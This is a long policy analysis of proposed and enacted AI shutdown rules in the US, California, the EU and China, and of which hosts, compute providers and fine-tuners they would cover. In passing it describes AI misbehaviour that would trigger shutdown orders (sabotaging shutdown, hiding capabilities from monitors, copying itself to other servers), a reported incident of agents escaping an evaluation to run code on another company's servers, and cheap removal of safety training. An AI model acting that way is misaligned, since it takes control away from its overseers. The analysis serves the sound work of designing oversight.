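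Amodei did not discuss hosts or shutdown duties in the statement, but he argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He might object to a shutdown duty on hosts for the same reason. But a legitimate host can have criminal customers, and one purpose of the duty would be to cut them off.

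Supporters of host duties could reply that testing before release isn't enough, because somebody may fine-tune the model afterwards. Testers could try to make the model more dangerous before release, and Williams and colleagues want developers to account for likely modifications when they assess risks, but doubt that developers can predict every one. O'Brien and colleagues add that researchers sometimes discover new ways to get more out of a model long after its release.

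Testing also depends more on other countries. Amodei accepts that it would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might take part because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. A duty on American hosts would not need China's agreement, but it could not recover a pathogen design that a user had already obtained. The case for testing first is therefore strongest where a single misuse could do irreversible harm.

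### Control in the data centre

Another option is to build control into the data centres and chips that AI models run on. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that compute providers help enforce AI rules much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering by keeping records, checking who their customers are and blocking illegal payments. Compute providers would record how much computing power their largest customers use, check whether this matches what those customers have reported, and restrict customers who break the rules. They would also help protect model weights from theft.

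Suppose a law required a licence to run a very capable model for the public. A compute provider might recognise from the activity on its chips that a customer was running inference on a large scale. It could then ask to see the customer's licence. If the customer didn't have one, the provider could report it to the regulator, reduce its computing power or cut it off.

Heim and colleagues assessed which parts of such a scheme were technically possible in 2024:

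| Task | Feasibility for a compute provider |
|---|---|
| Measuring how much computing a large job uses | Feasible |
| Recognising large-scale training or inference | Likely feasible |
| Checking details of a customer's code or data | Not possible without seeing the code or data |
| Cutting off a customer's account | Highly feasible and already widely used |
| Cutting off a particular model | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |

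A compute provider ordered to stop a particular model might therefore not know which customers were running it. It could cut off a customer's whole account, but that might also stop unrelated work. Heim and colleagues thought further technical work might solve this problem. Confidential computing, for example, might one day let customers prove facts about what they are running without revealing sensitive data.

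An inference provider knows which models are in its catalogue, so it can act more precisely than a compute provider. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of compute providers, but noted that their approach could still help if governments wanted to regulate such services. They also presented their scheme as a way to supplement rules on AI developers, not replace them.

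Heim and colleagues therefore disagree with people who would regulate hosts mostly about which companies to start with. They concentrate on customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of companies under scrutiny small. That focus would miss a small firm running a fine-tuned model on a few rented chips, but a duty on inference providers could reach the firm if it used one of them to serve its model. A duty that applied only to inference providers would not cover a large company that rented thousands of chips and ran the model itself, though its compute provider could still cut it off.

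Heim and colleagues warn that customers could avoid checks by splitting their work among several compute providers, unless the providers report in a standard way that lets regulators combine their reports. Customers could also move to countries with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. Other researchers have studied building verification and enforcement into the chips themselves, which might extend control to machines that no cloud company owns.

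## Which hosts American bills and laws would cover

The federal AI Kill Switch Act would impose a shutdown duty on companies that run powerful models for others, whether or not they trained the models. California's bills and laws have mostly applied to companies that train models, although one vetoed bill would also have put a separate duty on owners of large computing clusters.

### Who counts as a covered entity

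When Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, Anadolu Agency described it as a requirement for "major developers" to be able to disable their own models. The draft on Lieu's U.S. House of Representatives website has a different test. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar.
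- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

None of these conditions depends on who trained the model, so a cloud platform that earns enough from another company's model would meet them all. The draft also refers several times to the "developer or operator" of a technology, which suggests the drafters knew these could be different companies, though they defined neither word.

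The definition could include a company that has no copy of the weights. Suppose a software company builds a legal research assistant on a laboratory's API and earns $600 million a year from it. The company operates a system that incorporates the laboratory's model, so the definition would probably cover it. It could cut off its own customers' access to the model, but not anyone else's.

The definition would probably exclude companies that only rent out chips, because their customers operate the models, and repositories, because they store weights without running them. The draft also exempts anyone who operates a model, or makes it available, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

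A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that price.

The draft leaves the bill's number and committee blank. Anadolu's account of the introduced bill gives the same thresholds, triggers, deadlines and fines, so the sponsors probably changed little before introducing it. At that point the bill still had to get through committee and both chambers. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

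### Five invented companies

The definition is easier to understand with some numbers. Imagine five companies that deal with two powerful models:

- A laboratory spent $300 million on computing to train a closed model, and earns $4 billion a year from selling access to it.
- A cloud platform runs the laboratory's model on its own machines. Customers paid the platform $900 million for it last year, and the platform passed $700 million of that on to the laboratory.
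- A publisher spent $150 million on computing to train an open-weight model. It uploads the weights to a repository and offers no service of its own. It earns $3 billion a year from advertising and nothing from the model.
- An inference provider earns $200 million a year from serving open-weight models, including $80 million from the publisher's.
- A small host earns $6 million a year from serving fine-tuned versions of the publisher's model, including one that a medical software company uses to read X-rays.

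| Company | Runs a model for others | Revenue from the model | Covered entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes | $4 billion | Yes |
| Cloud platform | Yes | $900 million | Probably |
| Publisher | No | None | No |
| Inference provider | Yes | $80 million | No |
| Small host | Yes | $6 million | No |

Whether the cloud platform qualifies depends on how it reports its revenue. If it sells the model as its own service, its gross revenue is $900 million and it qualifies. If it acts as the laboratory's sales agent, it might report only the $200 million it keeps, well below the threshold. This would give a platform a reason to rewrite its contract if it wanted to avoid the duty.

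The inference provider is too small to qualify, but a change of owner could alter that. The draft counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control one another or have the same owner. If a cloud company that earned $450 million a year from the publisher's model bought the inference provider, the two would together earn $530 million a year from the model, and the provider could become a covered entity without changing its service.

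No company in the table would have to be able to stop the publisher's model, even though the model cost more than $100 million in computing and is therefore a covered technology. The company that trained it doesn't run it, and the companies that run it are too small. If a copy went wrong on the small host's machines, the Secretary could not order any of these companies to switch it off.

This fits what Lieu told CNBC in August, that his bill would not affect open-weight models. But the draft has no exception for them. The bill would not cover the hosts in this example because they earn too little, and a host that earned $500 million a year from an open-weight model would be a covered entity. Lieu's description is therefore fair for small hosts, but it could be wrong for the largest cloud platforms.

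### What the draft leaves unclear

The draft doesn't mention fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuned model's training cost includes that of its base model. Suppose a customer of the cloud platform spends $50,000 fine-tuning the laboratory's model, and the platform then serves the result. The new model would clearly be a covered technology if the Secretary included the $300 million that the laboratory spent, but not if the Secretary counted only the fine-tuning, which cost about 1/2,000 of the threshold.

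The draft's phrase "developed utilizing a quantity of computing power" fits the broader reading slightly better, since nobody could have made the derivative without the original training. The broader reading also avoids the odd result that the platform would have to be able to stop the laboratory's model but not a version that a customer had trained not to refuse requests. Neither reading covers the small host, because it earns too little to be a covered entity.

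The price of computing creates a similar problem because it tends to fall. The draft doesn't specify whether the Secretary should use the price when the developer trained the model or the price today. If cloud computing became 40% cheaper, training the publisher's model would cost $90 million at the new price, which would put the model below the threshold even though it was just as capable.

It is also unclear whether the $500 million has to come from one model. Suppose the inference provider grew to earn $2 billion a year, with $100 million coming from each of 20 open-weight models that had each cost more than $100 million to train. The provider would be far over the threshold if the models were counted together, but far below it if they were counted separately.

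The draft uses the singular, "such technology", which favours counting each model's revenue separately. But companies often replace their models, so separate counting could exclude businesses the drafters presumably had in mind. A laboratory that released a new model every four months and earned $400 million from each would make $1.2 billion a year without reaching $500 million from any one model. Combining the revenue seems more sensible, though it would also cover hosts with large catalogues of models.

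The most important uncertainty for hosts is which models the capability duty covers. A covered entity would have to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". If "of" means that the company owns or trained the model, the cloud platform would be a covered entity but would not have to be able to stop anything. Anadolu seems to have read the bill this way when it wrote of developers disabling "their own models".

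A more natural interpretation is that the duty applies to whatever the company runs for its customers, because it would be strange to define covered entities by what they operate and then excuse those that operate somebody else's model. Under this interpretation, the cloud platform would have to be able to stop the laboratory's model on the platform's own machines.

The same wording could create a problem for companies that publish weights. If the publisher earned $600 million from a paid API, it would become a covered entity. It would then have to be able to stop inference of its model, but it could not stop the copies on the inference provider's machines. Read literally, the bill would bar a large company from both selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Lieu evidently doesn't want this, and a court would probably avoid reading the bill that way. Congress could settle the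 matter by limiting the duty to systems the company controls.

### The annual rulemaking

The Secretary could resolve many of these questions. The bill would require the Secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The work would fall to the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's agency for protecting computer networks and essential services.

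The director would have to consider whether the costs would unduly burden small businesses, a factor that would favour leaving out small hosts. The director would also have to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, such as cyber operations or biological weapons. Other factors are what the models can do, how companies deploy them and "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available".

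The last of these is the only part of the draft that deals with open weights, and a Secretary could use it either to cover hosts or to exempt them. One Secretary might reason that nobody can recall a published model, so hosts are the only companies able to limit its use. That Secretary could lower the revenue threshold to $50 million, for example, which would make the inference provider a covered entity. Another might exempt everyone who serves open models in order to encourage their development. The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use is the only one the Secretary could not change.

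This flexibility would help the law keep up with the industry, but it would leave hosts unsure from year to year whether the law applied to them. A company that the Secretary added might sue, arguing that Congress chose the $500 million threshold deliberately. Congress would in effect be letting the Secretary, whose views could change with each administration, largely decide which hosts the law covers.

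The timetable looks rushed. The rule setting out the capability duty would also be due within 90 days, but the agency would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Companies might therefore have to build their controls three months before the standards came out.

### What could trigger an order

To decide whether a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

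- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

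The draft's examples of loss of control all involve a model acting against the people in charge of it, such as by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Much of the case for including hosts, however, concerns people who deliberately misuse a model that is working as designed.

A Secretary could still treat misuse as loss of control, although this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. If a criminal uses the inference provider's service to attack a bank, for example, the model is pursuing a goal that neither the publisher nor the provider intended.

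Derivative models raise a further problem because the developer and the operator may have different intentions. Suppose a company fine-tunes the publisher's model to carry out cyberattacks, which the original developer doesn't intend, and then runs it for clients. The draft doesn't specify whose intentions matter here, or whether the company that fine-tuned the model counts as its developer.

The bill's exclusion for testing could also matter. Anadolu pointed out that the July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so it might not have triggered the bill's emergency powers. That is probably right, but OpenAI would have had to argue that the exclusion applied, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI's agents were no longer in one when they ran code on another company's servers.

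### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary would issue an order to "the covered entity at issue" and could require only action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. If the Secretary ordered the cloud platform at noon on a Monday to stop serving the laboratory's model, the platform would have until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would count as refused if no decision came by the following Monday.

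The platform could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of its issue. Unless a court intervened early, a mistaken order could cost the platform a week of sales, or about $17 million.

Only the company that received the order could use these procedures. If the Secretary ordered the laboratory to shut down its model everywhere, the cloud platform might receive a notice and lose the service, but the bill would not entitle the platform to ask for reconsideration. The draft also has no provision for when an order ends, so a company might have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift it.

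Ignoring an order would be far more expensive for the platform than obeying it, because the maximum fine of $20 million a day is about eight times what the platform earns daily from the model. If a later rule covered the inference provider, each day it ignored an order could cost it a tenth of its annual revenue.

The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, and would consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and record, and whether it acted in good faith and reported the problem itself. The list doesn't include the company's size or ability to pay, though the Secretary could weigh anything else that "justice may require". The draft excuses trivial violations and technical defects if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery, which could help a host that finds a fault in its shutdown controls during a test.

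### SB 1047 and the limits of a developer's control

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu proposed his. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics feared the bill would stifle innovation and crush the open-source community, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public.

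SB 1047 settled several questions that the federal draft leaves open. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the calculations that chips perform, at a cost of more than $100 million. It measured that cost using prices at the start of training, so a model would stay covered even if computing later became cheaper.

It had a separate test for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. The cloud customer that spent $50,000 fine-tuning the laboratory's model would have been far below that threshold. In such cases, the result was supposed to be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer stayed responsible.

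The drafters seem to have made a mistake in that definition. It describes a derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out most cheap fine-tuning, including the cloud customer's. The drafters presumably meant to include it, but a developer's lawyers could have argued that the definition excluded it.

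The definition of a full shutdown mattered most for hosts. It meant stopping a covered model, its training and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer that published its weights would not have broken the law by failing to stop copies on other people's machines. This removed the impossible duty that a literal reading of the federal bill might create, but it left those copies for somebody else to shut down.

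SB 1047 gave part of that job to the owners of computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of closely networked machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second and could be used to train AI. At its full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform the 10^26 operations in the definition of a covered model.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to verify who the customer was and how it was paying, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to "train or operate" models.

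The word "operate" extends this duty to inference. The operator would only have had to stop the customer's machines, along with any unrelated work on them, so it wouldn't have needed to know which model the customer was running. Heim and colleagues found that compute providers usually can't tell.

The two bills would have very different effects on the five invented companies:

| Company | Shutdown duty under the AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown duty under SB 1047 |
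|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud platform | Probably, for models it serves | Only for large customers' rented machines |
| Publisher | No | Yes, but only for copies it controls |
| Inference provider | No | No, unless it also rents out a large cluster |
| Small host | No | No |

If an inference provider rented enough computing power from a cloud platform, SB 1047 would have required the platform to be able to shut down the rented machines, along with every model on them. The bill would not have covered an inference provider that owned its machines and sold only access to models, since it neither trained models nor rented out computing power.

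Cluster operators would have faced small fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have paid up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $30 million for the laboratory, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

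SB 1047 also gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown. It required the developer to be able to shut its model down and to describe the conditions under which it would do so. If the developer broke the law, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

### The law California has now

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose better rules, and the legislature drew on their work in a narrower law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown duty.

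SB 53 covers companies that train models. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes.

Under the law, a fine-tuned version of a frontier model might itself count as a frontier model, because of the total computing power used to train it, including the original model's training. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. The medical software company could therefore own a frontier model without having a frontier developer's duties. Congress could copy this approach if it wanted derivatives to count as covered technology without regulating everyone who makes one.

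SB 53's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million a year in total revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The federal bill uses the same threshold but counts only revenue from the technology. The publisher earns its $3 billion from advertising, so the federal bill would not cover it, but it would be a large frontier developer in California if its training run was big enough. SB 53 also counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so the publisher would have to issue a transparency report when it released the weights.

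Hosts have no duties under California's SB 53 unless they also train frontier models. They can report incidents voluntarily, because the state's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. A host's report is useful when a published model causes an incident on the host's machines and the developer doesn't hear about it, but in that case no one is required to tell the state.

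In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies or less advanced models could pose catastrophic risks in future and that more laws might then be necessary. State officials will review the law's main definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. They can only recommend changes, whereas the federal bill would let the Secretary make them.

### Newsom's order and the November report

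Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after the incidents of summer 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, mentions AI agents that defeated companies' security controls and people who apparently tried to use AI to create biological weapons. It also claims that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies have their headquarters in California. If so, a state law could reach many important developers, though federal law might not allow it.

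The order gave state agencies until November 16 to advise on whether California should require a kill switch for frontier models and whether it would work. The order does not require one, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* shows. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the other proposals under consideration, including placing independent auditors inside laboratories and broadening the definition of a reportable incident to cover events like the Hugging Face attack. Like SB 53, these proposals were aimed at frontier companies.

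The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown. This power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would also have to develop containment plans for shutting down their models, which outside experts would verify. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this as a requirement for developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down.

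California's proposed power differs from the House bill's in several ways. Officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, without waiting for an incident, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, which the House bill doesn't require. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it.

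According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the proposal is meant to include several layers of intervention, not a simple on-off switch. Companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days, and 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks. A host that kept the only activity records for a model would be under pressure to share them quickly with the developer, even if the deadline applied only to the developer.

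The plan involves hosts mainly through its containment protocols. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would prepare these with cloud providers. The protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test them regularly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

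If this account is accurate, the laboratory would have to arrange with the cloud platform how to stop its model on the platform's machines. That would solve much of the problem of closed models that other companies resell, but it wouldn't place a legal duty on the platform. If the platform failed to act, the state might have to pursue the laboratory, which would then have to enforce its contract with the platform.

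Al Bayan also reports that the authors accept how hard it would be to disable models already deployed on independent outside servers. The publisher could not negotiate a containment plan with every host that might download its model, since many would download it without telling the publisher. The inference provider and the small host could stop their own copies, but the plan as reported gives primary responsibility to the developer.

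Under that plan, the state would step in when the developer was unable or unwilling to act. An order might work on an unwilling developer, but it would achieve nothing if the developer was unable to act because the model was running on somebody else's machines. The state would then need the power to order the host instead.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Al Bayan reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them. Newsom's September order gives the state until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for organisations that want to become independent verifiers, so even if a bill passed quickly, there might not yet be anybody qualified to test the switches.

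## How European and Chinese rules treat hosts and fine-tuners

The European Union and China both have rules in force that let officials act against an AI model or service, but the rules put the main duties on different companies. The EU's power to withdraw a general-purpose model applies to the company that developed it and put it on the market. China's rules for generative AI apply to whoever offers the service to the public, whether or not they trained the model.

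### Who is who in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, separates models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, like the invented publisher's open-weight model. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, create three roles that matter here:

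- The provider of a general-purpose model develops it, or has somebody develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name.
- The provider of an AI system does the same with a system, or puts the system into service under its own name.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for something other than a personal, non-professional activity.

"Placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the *first* time, which leaves out most hosts. The publisher places the model on the market when it uploads the weights to a repository. If the inference provider starts selling access a week later, the model is already on the market, and the inference provider didn't develop it. The European Commission (2025) similarly says that if one company develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository, the developer is the provider.

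The inference provider is probably not a deployer either, because its customers use the model. EU law calls companies in the middle of a supply chain "distributors", but the AI Act limits that term to those who make an AI *system* available, so nobody can be the distributor of a model. The Act's recitals give a user interface as an example of what turns a model into a system. A company that sells only API access to open weights therefore seems not to be covered, though one that adds a chat window may be.

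An exception could make some hosts responsible for models they had no part in training. If a developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use inside, but another company builds it into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider.

### The power to recall a model

The Commission's strongest power over a model is in Article 93 of the Act, which lets it request that providers restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). A provider that ignores such a request can be fined.

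The process looks slow for an emergency. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can first evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, but it must consult a board of national representatives beforehand. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall, but the AI Office has described talks with the company as its first choice. The European Commission explained that the office may turn to formal powers when those talks are not sufficient.

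Article 93 mentions only providers, so the Commission could not use it to order the inference provider to stop serving the publisher's model. It could send a request to the publisher, but it is unclear what the publisher would then have to do, because the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems and not for models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market through the supply chain, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the words have similar meanings for models, the publisher could comply with a withdrawal by taking down its files, but it could not comply fully with a recall because it has no way to disable the inference provider's copy.

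The power should work better for the laboratory's closed model, because the laboratory could stop its own service and use its contract to make the cloud platform stop too. The platform would still have no duty to the Commission under Article 93.

These powers date from August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), which puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply with their duties under the Act.

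The EU also amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's page shows no change to Article 93. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Omnibus gives the AI Office more authority over AI systems, including those from the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer and those in very large online platforms and search engines. None of these changes creates a new shutdown duty for an independent host running another company's open weights.

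### Duties to stop high-risk systems

The Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in areas such as hiring and some safety-related parts of regulated products. For these systems, the law does divide the job of stopping a dangerous product among parties along the supply chain. These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

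The medical software company from the earlier examples shows how the duties would work. The company fine-tunes the publisher's model, builds an X-ray program around it and sells the program to hospitals under its own name. A small host runs the model for the company. In this example, the program counts as high-risk, as medical AI often does.

The company is the provider of the system, though not of the publisher's model, so if it has reason to think the program breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the program. A hospital that uses the program is a deployer. If the hospital has reason to think that using the program as instructed could endanger people's health or safety, it must notify the company and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

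Neither duty applies to the small host. In practice the company would probably ask the host to switch off the model, and the hospital could stop sending it X-rays. But if the company went bankrupt and the host kept the service running for other hospitals, Articles 20 and 26 would not require the host to stop.

If the host listed the finished program in its own catalogue and sold it to hospitals, it would be a distributor and have more duties. A distributor that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure somebody else does. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a shutdown duty for a company that neither built nor modified the product, but it covers only high-risk systems.

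A host can also become the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on such a system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes what a system is for so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, but usually has to help the new provider by supplying documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out this assistance in more detail.

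Rebranding therefore matters more for systems than for models. If the small host sold the X-ray program under its own brand, it would take on the provider's duties unless a contract assigned them differently. If the inference provider renamed the publisher's model and sold API access to it, Article 25 would not make it the provider of the general-purpose model, because the article concerns systems.

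One part of Article 25 does apply to a company that only runs a model. A business that supplies a model or service for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help it will give. The small host would need such an agreement with the medical software company. A careful software company would include a term for quick shutdown on request, though the Act doesn't specifically require one.

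Some of these boundaries may become clearer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act has no exact rule for when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a test. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for harm on a very large scale). As a rough guide, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

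To see how high that is, imagine that the publisher's model has 250 billion parameters and that the publisher trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

One third of that is 10^25 operations. The fine-tuned model has the same number of parameters as the original, so a company would need to train it on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to reach that threshold. The medical software company might use 100 million tokens, which would take 1.5 × 10^20 operations, or 1/200,000 of the compute used for the original training.

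If a fine-tuner does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed number instead. The threshold is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would include the publisher's.

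Here is how three companies that fine-tune the publisher's model would fare:

| Company | Operations used | Original's compute known | Original's compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software company | 1.5 × 10^20 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Translation company | 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
| Coding company | 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider | Provider |

Oddly, the translation company's position depends on what it knows about the model's training compute rather than on what it has done to the model. A developer that keeps this figure secret could therefore give its customers extra legal duties, although customers with open weights can count the parameters and may be able to estimate the rest of what they need to work out the compute.

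The coding company would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Its paperwork would cover only its own changes. The Commission could also send it an Article 93 request about the modified version, so a fine-tuner could face a recall even if the host serving its model could not.

The one-third line could miss someone who cheaply undoes the safety training of the publisher's model, as researchers did with Llama 2, because this takes far fewer than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that such a person isn't a provider, since it describes fine-tuners as providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above one third. One could argue otherwise, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant, and the compute figure is only "indicative". The guidelines aren't legally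 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently large enough to make the modifier a provider. It designed the rule mainly for a future in which companies spend much more on modifying models, and it may change its approach. Until then, for nearly all the fine-tuned models on a host's servers, the fine-tuning will not have made anyone a provider.

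A footnote in the guidelines is relevant to hosts that let customers fine-tune a model through an API without receiving the weights. The Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding whether the customer or the original provider made the modification. By the same reasoning, an inference provider that fine-tunes an open model for a customer and keeps the resulting weights might count as the modifier, though this would matter only if the fine-tuning crossed the compute threshold.

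### What the open-source exemption removes

Developers of open models are exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The publisher's model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the publisher would have all the usual duties unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission keeps its recall power even over smaller models that qualify for the exemption.

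To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence doesn't count if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to obtain a separate licence. The developer can sell a hosted version, but keeps the exemption only if it also offers the model as a free download. Other companies can therefore host any model that qualifies.

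The exemption hardly matters to an inference provider, which doesn't have the duties it removes. But a developer outside Europe that releases a smaller open model needs no EU representative, so the Commission may have no one nearby to contact about a problem. A European host that runs the model may be easy to find, but it has no duty under Article 93.

The Act has a separate exclusion for AI *systems* released under free and open-source licences, but the exclusion doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties. The medical software company would still have to follow the high-risk rules if it released its X-ray program under such a licence.

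### China's rules for whoever offers the service

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other agencies in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The rules define a provider as any organisation or person that uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through an API.

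This definition doesn't depend on who trained the model. If the inference provider sold the Chinese public access to the publisher's model, it would itself be a service provider. The publisher would not become one just by uploading the weights, since the measures exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

The measures are harder to apply when an inference provider sells to other businesses. A company that puts a model into a public chatbot is clearly offering a service to the public. The inference provider that supplies the model through an API might be too, because the definition mentions interfaces, but it could argue that it serves only businesses and that its customers serve the public. The measures don't resolve this, so both companies might have duties for the same chatbot response.

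Under Article 14 of the measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is doing something illegal with the service, it must act against that user, with responses ranging from a warning to limiting functions and suspending or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the user.

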